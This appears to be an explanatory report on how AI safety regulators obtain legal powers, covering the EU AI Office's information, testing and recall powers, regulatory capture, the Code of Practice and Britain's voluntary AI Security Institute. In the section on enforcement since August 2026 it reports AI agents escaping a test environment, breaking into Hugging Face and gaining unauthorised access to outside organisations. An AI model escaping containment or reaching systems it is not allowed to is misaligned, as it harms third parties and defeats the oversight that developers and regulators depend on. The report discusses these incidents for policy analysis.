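# How AI safety regulators acquire their legal powers and tools

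## What a regulator's legal powers are and who can grant them

An AI safety regulator is a public body that oversees companies building artificial intelligence to prevent serious harm from accidents, misuse, or systems that escape human control. These bodies are new and differ considerably. The European Union's AI Office has powers fixed by statute, while Britain's testing institute cannot compel anyone to do anything. Several American states rely on private auditors, and in China the regulator writes its own rules. Much of the recent law in Europe and the United States concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These laws usually define frontier developers by computing power, revenue or spending.

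Officials who want to read a developer's internal test results or delay a release need either a legal basis or the developer's consent. A legislature can provide the legal basis, a regulator can interpret existing law as providing it, or the industry can grant it by agreement. Legislatures, regulators and the industry all have reasons for shaping it that may have little to do with safety.

### Mandate, power and tool

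A regulator's mandate defines which firms it oversees, for which risks and towards which goals. A power is something officials may lawfully do to a firm, or demand of it, whether or not the firm agrees. A tool is the means by which they use that power. For example, the mandate of the Federal Select Agent Program in the United States covers people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. One of its powers is to inspect what those people do, and the tool is the inspection visit.

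In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) cite the programme as a precedent for AI because it applies at the research stage, before anyone has sold or released anything. They name three building blocks for a regulatory regime: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and some mechanism to secure compliance. These translate into a toolkit of five groups of legal instruments that a regulator may use.

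Regulators need information before they can do anything else, since they cannot object to a training run they don't know about. The options range from voluntary disclosure to compulsory reports, audits, site visits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Regulators can also be given access to the model itself, and a company's written description is a poor substitute for trying it.

Making rules means turning a general duty into specific ones, for instance by setting the amount of computing power above which a developer must register.

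A regulator that can grant or refuse permission can act before any harm occurs. It can require a licence for deployment, as medicines agencies do when they approve a drug for sale, or for development, as American aviation rules do when they require a special certificate for experimental aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, and feared that it would overburden the developers of 2023. They also noted that a deployment licence alone might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before releasing them.

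The power to order corrections covers intermediate measures, such as strengthening a safeguard, postponing a launch or withdrawing a feature. The strongest form is an emergency order, which stops or restricts an activity immediately, with the full hearing held afterwards.

A regulator's penalties can range from publishing an offender's name, which financial regulators in the United States and Europe already do, to imposing fines and revoking a licence. American securities law also lets the regulator bar people from serving as directors of listed companies.

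### Who grants powers, and through which layers of law

Normally, only a legislature can forbid an activity and then let a regulator decide the terms on which it may go ahead. Wills bases his proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* on such a ban. Developers would be forbidden to use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model unless they submitted to supervision, meaning continuing oversight by officials who see non-public information and have discretion to act on it.

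Regulators also extend their own powers by how they interpret the law. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes two American examples from the 1990s and early 2000s. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, responsible for national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, responsible for federal savings institutions, ruled that federal law overrode, or preempted, state mortgage laws for the lenders they oversaw. The agencies used this claimed power to reduce the rules on those lenders.

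Industry gives regulators powers by consenting to oversight, as when a developer invites the government to test its models, or by writing rules that officials later adopt. In some sectors, industry also runs a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's control.

Whatever the source, the details usually sit in several layers of text, and the layers differ in force and in who can rewrite them.

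| Layer | Who writes and changes it | Does it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Yes |
| Delegated rule | A minister, commission or agency, within limits that a statute sets | Yes, unless a court finds that it exceeds those limits |
| Technical standard | A standards body, often with company engineers on its committees | Only if a statute, rule or contract requires it |
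| Code of practice | A regulator, the industry, or both together | Usually not by itself, though following it may help to prove compliance |
| Guidance | The regulator | No, but it signals how officials will use their discretion |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Generally no |

Lower layers such as standards and codes matter more than their legal force suggests. Anderljung and colleagues recount that since the 1980s, EU product law has left technical specifications to standards, including what counts as "sufficiently robust", so a committee of engineers can decide what a statute requires in practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (the EU's legal term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks) fills a similar gap. Standards and codes can keep up with the technology better than statutes because they are quicker and easier to revise, but this also makes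 it easier to loosen a requirement quietly.

### Testing a model before release

If a legislature provides only that the regulator may test any frontier model before its release, other instruments have to supply most of the details. A delegated rule has to define which models count, how many days before launch the developer must hand one over, and what "release" means when a company's own staff have been using the model for months. A technical standard then supplies the test methods. Without an agreed method, a developer can dispute any unwelcome result. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described the available evaluations as bespoke and immature, and wanted them to depend less on the individual evaluator's judgment. A code of practice might settle whether testers receive a version with its safeguards switched off, and guidance can explain how serious a finding must be before officials ask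 for a delay. A developer may offer more in a voluntary commitment, but may later withdraw it.

Even with every layer in place, a regulator can learn little from testing if the terms of access are poor. For example, a regulator given only a chat window and three days could fully exercise its statutory right and learn almost nothing. Anderljung and colleagues ask that outside testers get the features that users will have, conditions close to real use, adequate time, and a quick way to re-examine a model after an update. They warn that shallow testing gives false assurance.

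Regulators also struggle to hire the staff they need, because drawing out what a new model can do takes people with long experience of the latest systems, and companies pay them more than governments do. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, finds that the usual remedies only partly solve the problem. Secondments build expertise but raise worries about a revolving door between regulator and industry. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under official observation, can give the firms that get in an advantage over others.

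Without a penalty for refusal, a developer racing a competitor loses nothing by denying the regulator access to a model, or by sending it over the night before launch. A fine deters this only if it exceeds the value of launching on time. A power to delay the release until testing ends would be harder to ignore, but the legislature would have had to grant that separately, because it is a power to withhold permission.

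### Conflicts of interest

Legislators seldom know enough about AI to write access terms or test methods themselves. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers tend to recognise their own ignorance and turn for expertise to large technology companies that have a stake in the outcome. The authorship of *Frontier AI Regulation* is a mild example. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, alongside academics and policy researchers, which shows how few people outside the industry could have written it. Industry involvement does not make its proposals wrong, and the paper calls for measures to keep regulation from entrenching the largest firms.

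A regulator's own interests can lead it to overreach or to be too lenient. Wills warns that the scope of supervision may widen over time, adding to the burden on firms and distracting officials from the gravest risks, and that supervisors may become too deferential towards companies that could one day hire them. Industry also has an incentive to propose rules that match what its members already do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest countermeasures that include requiring former regulators to wait before working for the firms they oversaw and involving many interest groups in rulemaking.

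### Regulatory capture

The worst outcome is usually called regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts away from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry. The idea owes much to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his paper.

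Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hinder substitute products, or fix prices. It often prefers barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then take a share of it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Small groups can get their way because citizens cannot practically vote on every issue and must leave wide discretion to representatives.

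He also examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. Across 48 states, these factors together accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter in a similar calculation for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits his theory but doesn't show that railways caused it. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are better evidence, because they allowed a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, to carry only half the load of a truck that served one.

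Carpenter and Moss object to this inference from effect to cause. Every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly, as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could contest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. By that standard, capture remains unproven even at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider perhaps the best American candidate.

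The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests deriving it from the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That standard is of limited use for AI, since many places have no such statute yet, and where one exists the industry may have helped write it. Carpenter and Moss accept that an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency.

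They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Strong capture destroys those benefits, so it would be better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. They use "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get rules or enforcement weakened, whereas Stigler had worried about firms getting rules made to shut out rivals.

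Both worries appear in arguments about AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because it would invite capture, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also expects pressure from others, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens.

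### Evidence from AI policy

The most careful early study of the question is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff; five with academics and researchers; six with people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation; and four with European and British policy experts. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose models.

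Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, which came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and selectively releasing or withholding information in nine. Deference to technical or social status came up in seven, as did companies' influence on the media. Interviewees described donations and gifts as currently important in only four interviews.

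Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared corrosive capture, in which industry influence produces weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One of those three doubted that regulatory barriers mattered much when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, so that it avoids new spending while competitors have to catch up.

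These counts measure what experts considered important, not what worked. The interviewer showed participants a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. No interviewee thought companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulatory bodies, but proposals for an industry-run AI regulator now raise that possibility.

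*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) presents a much darker view. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most frequent categories were shaping public discourse and knowledge, and breaking or contentiously interpreting existing laws such as those on privacy and copyright. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. Their findings differ from those of Wei and colleagues partly because the two teams counted different things. Wei and colleagues use the word "capture" only when influence produces a policy against the public interest, while Birhane and colleagues record tactics that could lead to capture and say they do not measure how much of it occurs. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a researcher would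 have to trace a particular provision from a company's request to the final text and show that the change harmed the public.

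## The EU AI Office: powers fixed by statute, details written with industry

In the European Union, the legislature gave the AI regulator its powers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, sole power to enforce its rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and put them on the European market. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, so it is part of the executive and not an independent agency (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

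All providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

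These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### From a first question to a recall

A case can start with information from outside the Commission. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. Under Article 89, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. The Office also runs a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission then decides whether to act.

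The European Commission normally starts with technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it calls a "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. The first formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must already keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the provider must supply the information. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own work.

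Officials can test the model themselves under *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. They may do this to check compliance only if the answers to their information requests were insufficient. That condition does not apply when they are investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the panel.

The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August. It lets officials ask for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can set a deadline and a minimum speed at which the model must respond. They can also make the provider switch off its logs so that it can't watch how they test the model.

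The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any ownership, management or staff they share with a provider, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have had such contracts. Doing so would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, but without that rule the Commission has to decide how much industry work is too much.

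The Commission can also request three kinds of corrective measures under Article 93. It can ask a provider to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

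A recall is the most severe of these measures, yet it has the fewest written conditions. Under the text, the Commission can order risk reduction only after completing an evaluation, but it can order a recall whenever one is "necessary and appropriate". General EU law would still require the Commission to show that a recall was proportionate, which would be hard without test results. The Office's capacity to test models therefore limits much of what it can order.

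A provider can also end a case by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may then make those commitments legally binding. This is faster than a contested decision and gives the provider some say over the remedy.

The Act does not require a licence, so a company may release a model without the Commission's approval. Some developers have still chosen to delay European releases.

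### What a fine can cost

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is 3% of that, or €600 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of a year's revenue.

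Lawfare also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model. The text in force has no such tier. With one, a company with a serious violation to hide would gain by refusing to cooperate, because the fine for refusing would be only a third of the fine for the violation.

It is less certain whether a fine of 3% of annual turnover would deter a large developer. That is about 11 days of turnover, and a company racing its rivals might value an earlier launch more than that. The EU's maximum fines are higher for breaches of its data protection law (4%) and its Digital Services Act for online platforms (6%). The prospect of losing the European market through a withdrawal or recall would probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

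Providers have several protections. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which the implementing regulation limits to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission generally must act within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

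### Details that the Commission writes

The Act leaves the Commission considerable control over which companies fall under the strictest rules it enforces. The Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk as hardware and training methods improve, using a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under authority granted by the Act. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or market reach are comparable to those of models above it.

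Non-binding guidelines address further questions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they help companies work out whether their model counts as general-purpose, whether they count as its provider, and what enforcement to expect. The guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 operations as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. They treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A court could reject these figures, but few companies will want to test them in court.

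The Commission also wrote the template for the public summary of training data, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, according to another *General FAQ*. The template determines how much a novelist or newspaper can learn about the use of their work, the kind of detail that legislatures rarely settle themselves.

The most consequential addition is in the implementing regulation of July 2026. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. The Commission created this power, in effect an emergency order, in its own regulation. The regulation rests on two passages of the Act, which authorise arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither passage mentions interim measures, and nor does Article 93.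 In the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the legislature granted that power in the statute.

The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 93 already allows it to ask for a restriction or withdrawal, and that providers' right to a prior hearing has an exception for emergencies, as the law firm Orrick (2024) noted. On that reading, the regulation only settles how quickly the Commission may use an existing power. The regulation also follows the opinion of a committee of member-state representatives. Still, if an interim order stopped a developer's European launch, the developer would have a serious argument that the Commission had exceeded its statutory powers.

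### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain in detail how. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Work on the code began on 30 September 2024 under the AI Office's supervision, with nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, other businesses, academics and civil society groups, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Independent experts chaired the working groups and drafted the text, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

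The Code is voluntary, but signing it has legal advantages. A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties until formal European standards exist. A provider that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. The Commission also considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. According to an announcement carried by EUbusiness, the Office promised to work closely with providers during the first year, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code.

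A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore still has to answer questions built around it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the questions that the Office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with all three chapters in another way.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

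Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained from the opposite side in April 2025 that model providers had enjoyed privileged access to the drafting. The providers attended dedicated workshops with the experts writing the Code, while most other participants had far fewer chances to influence those experts. The Commission had defended the arrangement from the start, explaining that the Code was mainly addressed to providers and that all participants would be able to read minutes of the workshops.

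That answer admits that access is unequal and defends this as useful. The defence is partly persuasive, since people who have never run a safety test on a frontier model will find it hard to write workable rules for one. The statute also gives providers a larger role. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all model providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academia "may support the process". However, minutes let others see the providers' arguments only after they have been made.

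Unequal access alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. Meta's refusal suggests that at least one of the largest companies found the result too demanding, though providers may still have won concessions that Meta considered insufficient.

### What the AI Omnibus moved to the Office

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, which became law on 8 July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Their aim was simplification, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendments also widened the Office's mandate.

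The change concerns AI systems, the products that people use, rather than the models inside them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI builds on its own models. The original Act already let the Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office now has exclusive responsibility for such systems, including those from companies in the same corporate group. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its complaints tool therefore covers such products from Google and Meta even when another company owns the underlying model, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* discusses. National authorities keep responsibility for most other systems, with exceptions that include AI in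 law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

The amendments left the Office with stronger investigative tools for AI systems than for models. In 2024 Orrick pointed out that the Act, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, did not directly empower the Commission to interview people or take statements when investigating a model provider. Articles 91 to 93 still contain no such power. For AI systems under the Office's exclusive control, however, a new Article 75a allows officials to inspect premises and interview anyone subject to the investigation, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

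Investigators looking into a chatbot could therefore visit the developer's offices and question its engineers, but for the model behind it they would have to rely on documents and remote tests. This limit could be a problem when the danger arises inside the company before any product exists.

The Omnibus also complicates the claim that the legislature fixes the Office's powers. With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose EU legislation. Parliament and the Council could amend the changes and voted on them, but the Commission, which gained the powers, wrote the first draft.

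### The powers in use since August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission first used its new enforcement powers soon after these incidents, before the end of August, although published accounts disagree about the date and about what the Commission required.

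Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while the Mondaq commentary dates them to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had already used its powers that week. Her account is consistent with Monday 24 August.

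The August requests were binding, although Mätzler gives their heading as "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU enforcement, a company is usually free not to answer a simple request, and the Mondaq commentary describes simple requests about AI systems in the same way. For models, though, the Act provides for only one kind of request. Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

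In practice, ignoring a first request may be less risky for a company than the statute implies. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request, and that the company would face a fine only if it ignored that one too. The Act also requires a request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but it doesn't require a warning about fines for failing to reply. A company fined after ignoring a single request might argue that the warning had not covered its case.

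The safety questions covered how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by humans or AI. Virkkunen also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Other questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not replied to informal enquiries about copyright.

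Euractiv reports that more than 30 recipients were sent the copyright questions. MLex reports that a Commission spokesman gave the same figure for requests on safety, security and training combined, sent to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The two reports may be consistent, because Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received questions beyond the general ones. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

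The Commission did not publish the names. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because officials had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Such dialogue saves both sides effort, but it also means that a cooperative developer can avoid a formal request. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developer avoided one because it gave good answers or because it had good relations with the Office.

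Two companies were named in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so these may be the same requests.

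Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and a test that goes wrong inside a laboratory may involve an unreleased model. According to Arab48, Virkkunen holds that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court disagreed, the Office would have little power over the internal use of unreleased models, where the summer's most serious failures occurred.

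A Commission spokesman also said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to the German trade site etailment, which relayed a report by Heise on 14 September. He said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. He described what Article 93 allows and did not announce a measure against any particular model. In mid-October, officials were still reviewing the replies to their August questions.

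According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, roughly one for each company that received a request. Outside experts can supplement them, and etailment reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. This contact is hard to avoid because the environments have to run the companies' models, but it gives two of the supervised firms early knowledge of how officials will examine them.

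### Rule-maker, enforcer and promoter

Under Article 1, in the copy held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Act is meant to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and support innovation while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Office works on both innovation and protection. On its website, the European Commission says the Office "actively supports innovators", citing the AI Continent action plan, which promotes growth and competitiveness, and the Apply AI Strategy, which encourages businesses to adopt the technology. According to the OECD, the Office also coordinates the network of AI Factories, publicly supported centres that give companies computing power and expertise.

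The Office's lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, supports its work on innovation and adoption as well as on testing and evaluating models.

The conflict would be sharpest if the Commission restricted or recalled a model. Businesses that had followed its advice to adopt AI would lose a model they relied on, and the same Office would have to answer for both policies. Action against Mistral would hurt one of the few European companies able to compete with American developers. In either case, the Commission could decline to act without saying that industrial policy had influenced it, because the Act almost always permits rather than requires it to act.

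The Office supervised the drafting of the Code, helps write the guidelines that interpret the Act, and judges whether companies comply. Combining these roles makes its expectations more predictable and lets the officials who test models quickly correct a rule that doesn't work. It also creates a less obvious problem, because these officials have a reason to defend rules they helped write and can relax a requirement by revising guidance, without a vote in Parliament.

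Existing checks mostly protect companies against an overzealous Commission. Providers can read the preliminary findings, reply to them, object to an outside expert and go to court. Someone who thinks the Commission is too lenient has far fewer options. A company that complains about a model provider may give its views before the Commission closes a case it has opened. The scientific panel can raise an alert, but the Commission need not act on it. EU law allows lawsuits over a failure to act, but these seldom succeed where a statute lets the Commission choose whether to act.

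The Commission sent binding requests to more than 30 companies within about three weeks of gaining the power, and the access rules it wrote for itself are more demanding than the statute's, so the record so far doesn't support a charge of passivity. But leniency is hard to detect because the Commission prefers to talk to companies privately and not to name those that receive requests. Moving enforcement to an independent agency could separate it from the promotional role, as could moving it to a separate Commission department whose decisions did not pass through the officials responsible for industrial policy. Neither would change who has the expertise to help write the next version of the Code.

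## Britain and Australia: safety institutes without legal powers

Britain set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests and studies AI models, years before it considered giving anyone the power to act on the results. Originally called the AI Safety Institute, it is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its job as examining and testing new types of AI and researching how to keep people safe as the technology advances.

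### Access by agreement

AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It assesses a model's safeguards, suggests improvements to the developer and gives ministers evidence on the risks. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in comments carried by Computer Weekly that the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people used a system.

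Developers have reasons to cooperate, because they get expert testing at public expense and their cooperation makes a binding law look less urgent. But they can refuse, or offer less access than the testers want. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a blog post by oliritchie, notes that if AISI finds a serious risk, it can only advise the developer. CAISI, the American testing centre, also relies on voluntary agreements, but the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

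AISI also has to protect its future access, because a developer may be less willing to share its next model if AISI publicly criticises the current one. Nothing suggests that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but the arrangement gives it a motive to do so.

As early as 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide adequate assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace voluntary access. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government later said it would consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role". A statutory footing of that kind would make AISI harder to abolish but give it no power over developers. In August 2026, eWeek's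 *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that ministers had not ruled out compulsory testing before release but had still not committed to it.

### What the Commons committee wants

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises the ten weaknesses that the MPs found in current safeguards. Four of them concern powers that no British regulator has:

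- access to models, which now depends on the developer's consent;
- independent verification of developers' safety claims;
- compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses;
- restricting or halting unsafe development and deployment.

The other weaknesses include undefined risk thresholds, poor protection for whistleblowers, unclear liability and weak controls on irreversible model releases. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

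The committee wants a new regulator with the power to require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks cannot be controlled. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give outside evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. These powers would apply during development, which would avoid the dispute in the EU, where lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

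Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting limits. Ministers would answer to Parliament for their decision, but the government's economic ambitions, which the committee shares, could also influence the limits. The MPs calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and they see AI testing as a future export industry. Compulsory verification would create customers for that industry, so testing companies will have their own views on what the law should require.

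A select committee can only recommend. The government doesn't have to introduce the Bill.

### Keeping the tester and the enforcer apart

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI. The main argument for this, made in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, is that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body. Engineers will discuss a model's weaknesses more openly with testers who can't fine their employer. If AISI could impose penalties, any finding could become evidence against the company, and its lawyers would probably want to review whatever the engineers handed over.

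Separating testing from release decisions also protects the quality of the tests. An agency that has allowed a release has more reason to want later results that support its decision than a tester who had no part in it.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, wants AISI itself to become the regulator, with power to license frontier developers. It argues that the government has already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. The government did promise this, but only for AISI's voluntary role, and a statutory body need not have the power to license or punish. ControlAI's stronger argument is that few people can test frontier models, so a separate regulator would either compete with AISI for them or rely on AISI's judgment. The EU avoids this problem by having one office both test models and enforce the rules.

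The hardest choice is which results AISI may share with the regulator. If it must share its results, developers will treat it as part of the regulator, and much of the benefit of keeping the two separate will be lost. If it must keep them confidential, AISI might know that a model is dangerous but be unable to tell the regulator, which could stop the release. One compromise would be to keep routine results confidential but require AISI to report anything above a defined level of danger. Developers would then know in advance which findings could lead to enforcement. The regulator would also need its own right of access to models so that it could repeat a test when a company disputed the result.

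### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While the committee was asking for a dedicated law, the government was adding a much smaller power to an existing Bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates security rules that have applied to Britain's essential services since 2018. A Lords debate in July 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, shows that ministers then had in mind large data centres, companies that control smart appliances' electricity use, and providers of outsourced IT support. AI developers were not on the list. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to the definition of a digital service to find out whether the Bill covered chatbots, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

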